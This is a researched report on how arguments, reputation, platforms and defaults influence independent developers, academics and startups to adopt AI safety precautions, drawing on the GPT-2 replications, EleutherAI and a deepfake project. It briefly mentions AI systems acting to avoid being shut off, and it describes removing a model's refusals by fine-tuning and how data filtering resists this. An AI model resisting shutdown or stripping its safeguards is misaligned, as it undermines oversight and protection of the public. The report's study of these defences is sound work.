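# What persuades AI practitioners outside frontier labs to adopt safety precautions

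## Who builds AI outside the frontier labs, and how persuasion can be measured

Most people who build or study artificial intelligence work outside the frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable general AI models. They include hobbyists, maintainers of shared software, university researchers and startup employees. Much of what they make begins with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds) anyone can download, run and modify. Hugging Face (2026), which operates the main site for sharing such models, reported that the site grew in 2025 to 13 million users and more than two million public models.

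Frontier labs publish safety policies for themselves, and legislators have written some laws with those few companies in mind. Many AI practitioners outside the labs are subject to neither, so anyone who wants them to take a precaution usually has to persuade them. Persuasion here includes pressure, payment and convenience as well as argument. A precaution is any step a person takes to reduce harm from an AI system, such as testing it, documenting its risks, limiting its release, or reporting a flaw privately before publishing it.

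### The four groups and the duties that reach them

Independent developers work for themselves, often unpaid, and few train a model from scratch. Instead, they fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on chosen examples, write small add-ons that give an image model a new style or subject, or compress a large model until it fits on a home computer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models from unaffiliated users drew 39% of Hugging Face downloads in its 2025 sample, slightly more than companies' models. These developers depend on whoever released the original model and on the site that hosts the result, so the rules most likely to affect them are the original model's licence and the site's own rules. The European Union's AI Act places few duties on them. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models apply to commercial activity,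 which probably excludes hobbyists, according to the guide *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), though the exact boundary was still unsettled when the guide appeared. As a rule of thumb, fine-tuning brings those duties only when it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Open-source maintainers look after the software that other people's AI work runs on, such as programs that load or test models. They decide which changes go in and how a program behaves by default. They depend on volunteers, donated time and equipment, and the sites that host their code. The EU AI Act does not require people who release such tools under a free licence to document them for the makers of high-risk systems. It only encourages them to adopt practices such as model cards, which describe a model's purpose, training, evaluation and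 limitations (Osborne, 2025, *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*).

Academics release papers, often with code, datasets or models. They need conferences and journals to publish their work, funders to pay them and, for large experiments, models and computers that universities can rarely afford to build. The AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Academics' duties come mainly from university ethics boards, grant terms and conference submission rules.

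Startup staff release products, usually built on someone else's model. Half of the 1,494 developers whom SlashData and Mozilla surveyed in May 2026 used both open models and closed ones, which customers typically reach through a supplier's servers, according to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*. The survey covered developers adding AI to applications at organisations of every size, not only startups. The choice of model affects safety because most closed models come with some content filters, while developers who download an open model have to add their own. The tools for doing so are new, duplicate one another and often do not work together, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025). Startups answer to customers and investors. The law also regulates their work more than a hobbyist's because they sell products, though they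 get the same relief as hobbyists when they only lightly modify another company's model.

The groups overlap. A doctoral student may also maintain a software library and upload fine-tuned models under a pseudonym, and the university's ethics board will probably see only the thesis.

Precautions depend on the work. Before uploading a fine-tuned image model, an independent developer might check whether it will produce nude pictures of real people. A maintainer might set a program to refuse model files that can run hidden code, unless the user switches the check off. An academic might remove names and addresses from a dataset of online conversations before publishing it. A startup might spend two weeks on adversarial testing before releasing a chatbot to its first customers.

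### What members of r/LocalLLaMA want from open models

It helps to know what independent developers care about when trying to persuade them. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run and adapt AI models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort the posts into 56 topics, and chose 23 topics relevant to their research questions. One researcher then read and coded a sample of the most-discussed threads. The paper reports this sample as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place and 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another, so its counts are best treated as approximate.

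Members repeatedly brought up control. They complained that companies had changed online models without notice and broken work that depended on them, whereas a downloaded model stays the same. They wanted to keep private material on their own computers, including, in one case, conversations from therapy. They liked being able to experiment without worrying about usage charges. One member estimated that processing eight billion tokens (words or pieces of words) at home had cost $20 in electricity, against $400 from the cheapest online supplier. Many also resented safety filters, which one member compared to "a dull knife that can't cut". Members used unfiltered models for horror stories and erotic role-play, among other things.

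Safety regulation was unpopular in these threads. Critics saw it as a way for large companies to shut out competitors, and they doubted that withholding a model would stop determined fraudsters. Lee and colleagues conclude that members see little risk in misuse, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Their list of codes records 14 comments that rated risk as high and 14 that rated it as low, and the example they print of a high rating concerns lonely users of companion apps and the harvesting of their data, rather than fraud.

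Members also did not object to precautions in general. The sampled threads include two security advisories about GGUF, a common file format for locally run models, one of which covers the dangers of malicious files. One commenter told a developer that a program should collect data about its users only if they opt in. Members also challenged flattering test results, and the posters usually responded by running new tests or improving the model. Peer pressure can evidently get people in this community to do extra work, at least when it concerns a model's quality. Members plausibly welcome precautions that protect users and resist those that overrule them, though Lee and colleagues did not test this.

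Time is the other constraint. A developer of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, wrote in one thread that the project was chronically understaffed. Such a maintainer has to weigh a precaution that takes a week against the bugs waiting to be fixed.

These findings all come from the busiest discussions on one forum. Reddit's users are disproportionately young and male, and 99% of the forum's participants displayed no label that might have indicated what they do. Two of the findings, on cost and privacy, have support from outside the forum. Mozilla, reporting on the survey it ran with SlashData, listed these as developers' top reasons for choosing a model. The dislike of filters has no such support.

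### Agreement, formal compliance and substantive change

Suppose a developer publishes a free program that copies a person's voice from a short recording, and a critic asks for a safeguard against impersonation. The developer may reply that impersonation is a serious problem, which is agreement with a concern and takes no effort. The developer may add a line to the instructions telling users to get the speaker's consent. This is formal compliance, which means doing what a rule or request asks on paper, whether or not the work changes. Or the developer may rewrite the program so that it copies a voice only after the speaker has read a consent sentence aloud. This is substantive change, which means a change to the data, method, model, release or safeguards themselves.

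Agreement and change can each occur without the other. A developer who thinks concern about impersonation is silly may still build a consent check because a hosting site requires it, while a worried developer may never find the time. Formal compliance, such as writing a line about consent, has some value because it may make the developer think and gives a hosting site something to enforce. However, counting such lines measures only formal compliance, not substantive change. Even substantive change may not reduce harm, since anyone can delete the consent check from a program whose code is public.

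### Six means of influence

Argument means giving people reasons, in a paper or a private message, and leaving the decision to them. Reputation works through what peers, employers and journalists will think of someone who takes or skips a precaution. A platform or publisher can set conditions, for example by refusing to host a model without documentation or to print a paper with no discussion of its risks. Financial incentives include grants and prizes for careful work and the loss of customers, investors or payment services for careless work. Law adds penalties for people whom a statute covers and an authority can find. The remaining means is to make a precaution easier or make it the default, so that busy people take it with little or no effort.

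Drawing on a November 2024 meeting of more than 45 AI researchers and practitioners, François and colleagues judged that reputation often remains a key motive where regulation is missing or unsettled, and that easier tools are another powerful influence. Their judgment carries some weight because it reflects experience, but nobody at the meeting measured these influences against one another. Such comparisons are hard because the influences usually act together. For example, when a conference requires authors to discuss risks, they have to meet that condition, but they also hear an argument for doing so and know that colleagues will read what they write.

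### What different kinds of evidence can show

A survey can show how common an answer is among the people who responded. In SlashData's survey, 79% of the developers used open models, and 51% of those users ran them in a product already in service. The second figure is useful because "using" a model can mean trying it once. Surveys are weaker on safety, because most people can guess the respectable answer and it is easier to say one tests for misuse than to do it.

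By interviewing thirty maintainers at length, a researcher can learn why they ignored a warning, including reasons no questionnaire would have listed, but the sample is too small to show how common those reasons are. Reading forum posts, as Lee and colleagues did, has much the same strengths and limits, except that forum members have no interviewer to please and the researcher can't ask them what they meant.

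In a before-and-after comparison, researchers count some behaviour before a rule or campaign and again afterwards. This measures what people did rather than what they say. It shows that something changed, and roughly when, but other things happening in the same months may have caused the change. For example, Longpre and colleagues found that models whose makers disclosed their training data and made it available accounted for 79% of downloads up to 2022 and about 40% in 2025. If a platform had introduced a rule on data disclosure in 2023, a simple comparison would probably have shown disclosure falling afterwards, even if the rule had slowed the fall.

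A comparison with a control group deals with that problem by also following people whom the rule or message did not reach. If disclosure falls by 20 points in the control group and by 5 among the people the rule did reach, the rule may have prevented a further 15-point fall. The inference is strongest when researchers assign people to the groups at random, because then the groups differ at the start only by chance. Comparing two websites that happen to have different rules is weaker, since their users may have differed all along. Even a well-run experiment's results hold only for the kind of people, the message and the period it covered, and if the researchers counted only filled-in forms, they measured only formal compliance.

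Measured adoption also depends on whether one counts models or downloads. In the records that Longpre and colleagues analysed, 2,875 models accounted for half of all downloads on a site with 1.88 million models. If only the makers of those 2,875 models took a precaution, it would cover about 0.15% of models but half of downloads.

### Selection and displacement

People who comply with a request may have been careful already, a problem that researchers call selection. Imagine 1,000 developers who each release one model a year. Of the 200 who are careful, 180 test their models, compared with 80 of the other 800. A website then offers a badge to anyone who promises to test. The badge goes to 150 careful developers and 50 others, who test at the same rates as the rest of their groups, and nobody changes their behaviour. Badge holders test 140 of their 200 models (70%), while everyone else tests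 120 of 800 (15%). The badge appears to have raised testing by 55 percentage points, but developers tested 260 models both before and after it was introduced. To measure the badge's effect, the website could offer it to a random half of the developers and compare everyone who was offered it, including those who declined, with everyone who was not.

Displacement occurs when a discouraged activity moves to another site, tool or group instead of ending. Some members of r/LocalLLaMA predicted that if the trusted sites stopped carrying certain models, people would trade them through less secure channels. Suppose a site hosts 500 voice-copying programs without a consent check, each with 1,000 downloads a month, and bans them. A year later, 50 remain there undetected. The makers of 60 have added a check, 90 have given up, and 300 have moved their programs unchanged to a more obscure site, where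 each gets 300 downloads a month. The number of unchecked programs has fallen by 90% on the first site, but only from 500 to 350, or 30%, across both. Monthly downloads of unchecked programs have fallen further, from 500,000 to 140,000, or 72%, because the new site has fewer visitors. Measuring only the first site would therefore overstate the ban's effect, while counting only the surviving programs would miss most of it.

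## Arguments: the GPT-2 replications and tests of what convinces researchers

Argument is the easiest of the six means of influence to try, but its effect is hard to isolate because the person making the argument usually brings attention and status too. One useful case is a student who publicly changed his mind in 2019 about releasing a language model and wrote down why.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

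In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs of English. The company had trained it in four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, but at first published only the smallest. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that it feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the second size in May and the rest later, while looking for misuse. The full release took nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), and OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse.

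OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that other researchers could copy GPT-2, so its plan for a staged release relied on the restraint of people outside the company. OpenAI argued that staging the release would at least limit who copied the model early on and give the field time to discuss the risks.

### Connor Leahy's change of mind

Connor Leahy was a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning. On 6 June 2019 he announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained his own version of the largest GPT-2 model and would release it on 1 July unless someone showed him a convincing reason not to. He had spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money on the project, and Google had lent him the processors for free. He had already published two smaller models, one slightly larger than the biggest version OpenAI had released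 by then.

In a long essay posted the same day, Leahy argued for releasing the model and asked readers to prove him wrong. In an hour-long call, three OpenAI employees told him more about the model's possible dangers and the company's internal debates, but he still planned to release it. He then talked to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. On 13 June, Leahy announced in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would not release the model.

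The argument that persuaded him was mainly about norms among researchers, and he still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself. He reasoned that somebody will eventually build a truly dangerous model and will be under pressure to publish it quickly, since careers and market share can depend on being first. That person will find it much easier to wait if colleagues regard a delay for safety testing as normal and don't ridicule it. That norm has to exist before the dangerous model does, so researchers need to start respecting one another's safety concerns early, including concerns that turn out to be mistaken. Releasing a copy of GPT-2 over OpenAI's objections would have set the opposite precedent.

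However, Leahy already knew that his copy was poor when he refused to release it. In an *Addendum* posted the same day, he compared the two models on three standard tests of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. OpenAI's model scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, and his scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2, which anyone could already download. Withholding it was therefore a small sacrifice and gave the public very little protection. Leahy says the failure tempted him to publish the model and apologise. He decided against it partly because someone might have used the model as a shortcut to a stronger one, and partly because releasing it would have undermined his message.

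The sequence of events suggests that the argument persuaded Leahy, who kept his plan after an hour of friendly attention from a famous company and changed it after a conversation about norms. However, he also wrote warmly about how respectfully everyone had treated him, and readers at the time disagreed about whether the respect had mattered more than the reasoning. The respect probably made him readier to listen. He was also an unusually good candidate for persuasion, because he had published a deadline, an email address and an invitation to change his mind, whereas most developers simply upload their work.

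### The Brown University copy

That August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They adapted code from Grover, another group's text generator, and estimated that training took about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google again provided. Their model scored about as well as the original on most tests, so unlike Leahy's, it could be used in the original's place.

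In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues gave two main reasons for releasing their replication. First, OpenAI's strategy assumed that few people could replicate GPT-2, but two students with no language modelling experience had just done it, so a great many others could too. Second, the Grover paper had found that large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text, so people defending against misuse needed access to one. The team also reported several failed attempts to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions, whereas Leahy had received an hour of their time.

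These reasons don't really address the argument that persuaded Leahy. He could have granted that many people were able to copy GPT-2 and still thought that they should practise waiting. Gokaslan and Cohen could have replied that a norm protects nobody if any student with borrowed computers can break it, and that practising on a fairly harmless model delays useful research. The main question is whether restraint over a harmless model makes restraint over a dangerous one more likely, and neither case provides evidence on that. The Brown team's post does not discuss the argument about norms, and it is unclear whether anyone put it to them, so their release is not a clear example of the argument failing.

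The two cases do show that persuading one developer may achieve almost nothing when another can act alone. Suppose ten groups can copy a model, and an argument has a 90% chance of persuading each of them to hold back. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is about 35% (0.9^10). The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a well-meaning group can act for everyone, the member who most underestimates the harm tends to decide. A staged release can also fail without a replication. Stability AI tried one in 2022 for its image generator Stable Diffusion, and someone leaked the parameters 12 days after the company first offered access through its own servers.

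Restraint can still delay public access to a model. But even if Leahy's copy had matched OpenAI's, his refusal to release it would have kept such a model from the public for two months at most. Unanimous restraint in 2019 would have caused a longer delay, but training costs were falling fast. Willison (2024) pointed out in *GPT-2 five years later* that by June 2024 a person could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20.

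### EleutherAI, from releasing models to filtering their data

In July 2020, about a year after declining to release his copy of GPT-2, Leahy co-founded EleutherAI to copy its much larger successor, GPT-3. The group began as a chat server for volunteers and is now a non-profit research institute. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the US Senate that the founders believed OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 was holding back research, including research on such models' limitations and biases. In its first two years, the group released three models, each the largest open-source language model when it came out.

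EleutherAI defended this policy in *Why Release a Large Language Model*. It argued first that some safety research, such as studying how a model works internally, requires direct access to a large model, which researchers with little money could not otherwise get. Second, it argued that more than 99% of the damage had occurred when OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper, which showed that enlarging a known design was enough to build such a model. Well-funded organisations could then build their own, and several had. Finally, it argued that restricting language models would do little to protect the public, who could already be deceived with cheaper tools such as troll farms. However, EleutherAI would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what such a model might be able to do.

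The 99% figure has no calculation behind it. The reasoning around it is close to Gokaslan and Cohen's, and Leahy had come to share it. He told VentureBeat that the falling cost of convincing digital content would not be "meaningfully derailed whether we release a model or not". He kept part of his 2019 position, since the exception for unprecedented models implies that developers should sometimes wait. Leahy later wrote that EleutherAI had never favoured releasing everything and had delayed or withheld some of its discoveries, though outsiders can hardly check this. But he no longer treated another developer's decision to withhold a model as a reason to withhold a copy. The 2019 argument changed one release decision and seems to have had much less influence on the next ones.

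By 2025 EleutherAI was working on a precaution compatible with releasing a model. The maker of an open-weight model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads it can remove the refusals with further training, typically within a few hundred steps. A team from EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Ignorance*).

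The team searched the training documents for technical terms related to biological threats. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. In the strictest version, the team discarded all the flagged documents. In a milder version, they used a small AI classifier to identify harmless documents among those flagged in the last portion of the training data, and put them back. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, and running the classifier used less than 1% of the computation that training required.

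The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology, a harmless stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtered models scored much lower on these questions and performed no worse elsewhere. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models on biothreat-related text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods.

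A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone pastes into a prompt or that a search tool supplies. A second technique, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped prevent this, but none of the defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the information.

Filtering training data is probably an easier precaution to argue for than withholding a model, since the developer can still publish and gives up little. Some makers of biological AI models have also left dangerous data out. But only people who train a model from scratch can filter its data, which rules out most independent developers. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the method works, but not whether other developers will adopt it.

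EleutherAI now lists safety as one of its three areas of work and runs a programme with FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, on safer training of open-weight models. It is hard to credit this to the conversations of 2019, because Leahy no longer leads the group, models have become far more capable, and outside partners now share the work.

### Who decides in open language-model projects

Shlegeris had to persuade only Leahy, who alone controlled his model, but larger projects are more complicated. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. The projects ranged from volunteer efforts to research institutes, startups and large technology companies. In some, a company made the decisions centrally, and others were decentralised,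 but most had some formal structure. The developers' motives included widening access to AI, promoting open science, building up a regional AI industry and supporting more languages.

The researchers wanted to learn where and why people collaborate and how they govern the work, so the interviews are a better guide to who makes decisions than to how much weight those people give to safety. They do suggest that an argument might be most useful early in a project. Small, selected groups usually handle the early stages, and participation widens only after release. There are exceptions, such as BigScience, in which more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries helped to develop the BLOOM model. But in the typical project, an advocate of data filtering would need to convince only a few people and would have to find them before training began. Linåker and colleagues place guardrails and safety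 filtering of a model's outputs in a later stage, shortly before release, when changing what the model has learned would mean training it again.

### Interviews and reading lists

Leahy's case is only one example, so measuring how often arguments work requires presenting them to many researchers and recording what happens. Vael Gates did this in February and March 2022, interviewing 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all of them had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. Gates presented two arguments. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off.

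Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15%, or about 12 people, said it caused them to take a new action at work. These percentages are high for a single conversation, but there was no control group, and the answers came from yes-or-no questions that the interviewer asked people who had enjoyed the exchange enough to reply. Gates did not check the reported actions against any record of the researchers' work.

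The interest people expressed during the interview was a poor guide to what they later reported doing. None of those who reported a new action had said in the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Their actions may have been smaller, such as reading more or raising the subject with colleagues.

Researchers who were open to alignment work wanted specific projects close to their existing skills, so Gates concluded that advocates should present such projects rather than general philosophical ideas. A review of 161 studies of industry practitioners, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), similarly found a shortage of interventions suited to their daily work. Arguments that give people a task they can start soon have an advantage over arguments that only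 raise a concern.

Gates also worked with Collin Burns on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, which tested eight readings and recorded talks on about 28 randomly selected researchers who had published conference papers. The participants rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The favourite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, on how AI systems change as they grow. A talk on power-seeking AI by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, came last. Participants tended to prefer technical material by people in their own field, and several complained about philosophical arguments, speculation and a focus on extinction.

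This ranking is limited evidence of which arguments persuade researchers. Everyone received the material in the same order, with the authors' names attached, so a low score might reflect the argument, its position or its author's profession. One of the best-rated items was a talk by Gates. The mean "liking" scores for the top two were 5.7 and 5.4, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Most importantly, participants could like an argument without being persuaded by it. One reader of the results noticed that the popular pieces were milder about the risk of extinction, so participants may have preferred the pieces that required them to change their minds least.

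### Experiments on opinion

Many researchers already agree with the general case for caution. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of 524 people who had published at leading AI conferences, found that a strong majority wanted the field to prioritise safety research and wanted institutions to review work before publication. Leahy had come to support a norm similar to pre-publication review.

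Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether reading an argument changes opinions. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded, two-thirds of them academics. Each rated nine statements about AI risk, read one randomly assigned short passage, and rated the statements again. The four passages were a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, as a control, a *WIRED* article on AI that did not mention catastrophe.

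Concern about risk rose slightly after the readings, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage if split evenly, so Field could have missed a modest effect. The passages also took less than five minutes to read. The results suggest only that reading a few pages did not produce a large change.

Before reading, about 77% of the sample agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but the overlap shows that people can endorse concern in general without committing to much.

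Field also found that 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. People who knew the term well were less likely to think the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. That may be right, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the term. The sample also included safety researchers, whose presence would produce such a correlation even if learning the term persuaded nobody.

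The more recent *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found larger shifts, but among a different audience, people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes before the audience joined in. Among the 89 people whose answers from before and after the event Kestin and Soares could match, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

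Much of the change in estimates came from newcomers. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the experts had as much room to raise theirs. Ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion, though. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about AI and extinction, there was no control group, and respondents answered the second survey straight after hearing one of its authors speak. Still, if familiarity does weaken an argument's effect, results from public audiences will overstate its effect on AI practitioners.

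Half of Gates's interviewees reported a lasting effect, while Field could barely detect one. One possible reason is that a long conversation can answer a person's particular objections, as Shlegeris's did for Leahy, and a short passage cannot. Another is that Gates asked people whether the interview had affected them, which invites a polite yes, whereas Field compared participants' answers before and after reading. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning researchers to a conversation or a reading and asking both groups the same questions months later.

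### An experiment on what engineers built

Of these tests, Gates came closest to measuring behaviour by asking about new actions at work, but the answers were self-reported. Gates and Burns, Field, and Kestin and Soares measured only opinions.

An older experiment on a different problem shows that researchers can measure engineers' work directly. In *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), about 400 AI engineers each wrote an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics. The researchers randomly gave some engineers better training data, some stronger incentives, and others a reminder about bias or technical advice on avoiding it. They then checked 8.2 million of the algorithms' predictions for bias, so an engineer could not score well just by expressing concern.

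Better data helped partly because it contained less bias, but about a third of the benefit came from engineers working harder and responding more to incentives when they received it. The reminder in this experiment was much simpler than Shlegeris's case for a norm of restraint, and biased predictions are a different problem from the release of a dangerous model. But the same experimental design would work for many of the precautions advocates now urge on developers, such as testing a model before release.

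## Hosting platforms: an open-source face-swapping project and GPT-4chan

A hosting platform, meaning a site that stores and distributes code or models, can hide or remove a developer's work, a power Shlegeris lacked when he argued with Leahy. A volunteer project that makes face-swapping software gave in to that kind of pressure on some points and refused on others. The maker of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on hateful posts, lost his hosting but did not change his mind.

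### Interviews with eleven deepfake developers and users

A deepfake is a video in which software has replaced one person's likeness with another's. An anonymous Reddit user posted the first widely available program for making them, and volunteers built several open-source projects from it on GitHub, a site for sharing code. *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) reports on interviews, most about an hour long, with 11 members of one such project, which the paper does not name. Some wrote or tested the code, some moderated the project's forums, and others used the software for fun or for paid work. The researchers also watched the project's chat room and its activity on GitHub.

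They chose this project because it had publicly taken an ethical position, which makes it unusual. The interviewees had volunteered after a project leader passed on the invitation. Developers elsewhere are probably less willing to discuss misuse, so the precautions this project took may be rare. Misuse was a real risk, since the company Deeptrace had found in 2019 that 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without the consent of the person shown.

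### Why the developers refused technical limits

The leaders had discussed a filter that would stop the program from processing pornographic images, and a watermark that would identify its videos as fake. They decided against building such restrictions.

One reason was the project's licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone run the code for any purpose, change it and share it, and requires people who publish a modified version to do so on the same terms. A leader said this left the project unable to restrict its users, though he had helped to choose the licence. By the time of the interviews, changing it would have required the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. A moderator added that abandoning open source would "kill the project", because fewer people would offer free help.

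These are good reasons not to switch to a licence that forbids harmful uses, but they don't explain the missing filter, because the GPL lets developers include one even though users are entitled to remove it. Some participants also objected on moral grounds, feeling that forced restrictions would invade their users' computers. Members of r/LocalLLaMA objected to safety filters for similar reasons.

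Many participants also saw no point in a filter that anyone could delete from public code, but one thought a restriction would stop "a lot of people", though not very good programmers. In his experience, people who want to make this sort of pornography care about the result and have little interest in how the software works. Widder agreed with him on the Open Source Initiative's podcast (*Episode 4*), comparing such a filter to a speed bump and arguing that preventing even 10% of harmful uses would matter a great deal to the women who would otherwise have been victims.

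The 10% is an illustration, not a measurement. The participant's point also has a weakness, because one good programmer can remove the filter and share an unfiltered copy for everyone else to download. A filter's effect therefore depends on how hard that copy is to find, install and keep working, and Widder and colleagues recommend that researchers study this.

Other remarks in the interviews suggest that the developers did believe obstacles could deter abuse. Several took comfort in how difficult it was to make a convincing deepfake. One minor contributor guessed that the leaders kept the program hard to use on purpose, to weed out people with bad intentions. But one leader said he wanted to make the technology as accessible as possible. If difficulty deters some abusers, making the program easier to use will lead to more abuse, and a filter would prevent some of it.

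A leader's third reason was that filters would lead someone to fork the project, which means copying the code and developing it separately. Users would then move to a version with no ethical guidelines or moderators, so adding filters would be "shooting yourself in the foot". The history of DeepNude, an app that made fake nude images of women, gives this prediction some support. The app's creator withdrew it in 2019 after a public outcry, and GitHub removed copies that other people had uploaded, according to Slashdot's *GitHub Removed Open Source Versions of 'Deepfakes' Porn App DeepNude*. The Daily Dot reported that the apps kept spreading by other routes, but neither account gives figures, so the number of users may still have fallen sharply.

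The leader also predicted that "everyone" would switch to the fork, but people who make parodies or film effects would have little reason to leave a well-maintained program over a filter they never trigger, and someone would have to maintain the fork without pay. Users who wanted technical help with pornography could already get it on the forums of a pornography site that a rival project linked to from its GitHub page.

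Finally, many participants thought the technology was inevitable. The original algorithm was everywhere, other programs did the same job, and one man said "this genie's out of the bottle". One leader thought people had probably used the project to try to influence an election, but said they would otherwise have found another app. Gokaslan and Cohen had defended their copy of GPT-2 similarly.

Widder answered that open-source projects are usually short of labour, so volunteers who choose to work on something else do slow a technology down. The leaders' argument also seems inconsistent, because a rival program that caused the same harms would presumably have brought the same benefits in art and teaching, yet they thought those benefits worth years of unpaid work. Even if deepfakes in general are inevitable, the leaders still had to decide whether their own program would process pornography.

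Besides appealing to inevitability, participants argued that tools are neutral. They compared themselves to paint manufacturers, whom nobody blames for an offensive painting, and to the makers of Photoshop. One who made the Photoshop comparison conceded that face-swapping could do more harm. Widder objected that design makes some uses easier than others: a person can throw a gun like a frisbee, but it works badly as one. The paint comparison also addresses only blame. A toolmaker who deserves no blame for a misuse might still be able to prevent it with little effort, for example by adding a filter.

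Some leaders argued that more deepfakes would do good by teaching people to distrust video. Such distrust might protect voters from a faked speech, but it would do much less for a woman whose face is swapped into pornography, because she can suffer even if every viewer knows the video is fake.

### What the project adopted

The project's leaders put a statement on its GitHub page saying the software was for ethical uses and not for changing faces without consent. On the project's chat server, where more than 500 users were often online at once, discussing sexual content brought an immediate ban. Moderators refused technical help to anyone making pornography, which hindered inexperienced users because the program took a lot of manual setup. The project also adopted a code of conduct for contributors.

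None of this conflicts with Freedom 0, because the licence lets people use the code but doesn't oblige volunteers to help them. One participant said he had no duty to teach anyone how to put a film star's face into pornography.

The platforms played a large part in these changes. After news reports linked the project to non-consensual pornography, Google removed it from search results and GitHub required people to log in to see it. One leader said the public statements were a response to this treatment. He also worked with GitHub to delete pornographic images from discussion threads that predated his leadership, and he adopted the code of conduct partly because GitHub required one before it would lift the login requirement. A developer meeting a platform's specific condition is clearer evidence of influence than most interviews provide. However, the condition concerned how people behaved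 around the software and required no changes to the software itself.

The developers also had their own convictions. Another leader remembered the statement as a spontaneous agreement among people who "all happened to be in the same place". Many participants spoke respectfully of consent. One asked himself whether he would show a video to his mother, and the owner of a deepfake marketing firm followed the standards he had learned as a photojournalist. But they disagreed about what was acceptable. One thought it acceptable to make pornography of someone without consent as long as nobody else saw it. A leader who had no objection to pornography supported the complete ban because he did not want to spend time working out whether the person in a video was a consenting wife or a neighbour's 12-year-old daughter.

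Conviction and pressure are hard to tell apart in interviews after the fact. The platforms' actions better explain the timing, but conviction may explain why the leaders were willing to keep moderating at their own expense, even while complaining that the rival project seemed to have escaped similar treatment.

Their willingness had limits. When the program crashed, it could produce a log for the developers, who could sometimes see from it that a user was making pornography. One leader said he tried not to read those details. He acknowledged that "you could argue that I should ban people as soon as I see" them, but the reports helped him improve the software, and he could not stop people from using it anyway. He could still have stopped helping them, which was the sanction the project had chosen. Without the logs, the project could apply that sanction only if users admitted what they were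 doing, and another leader expected that they wouldn't.

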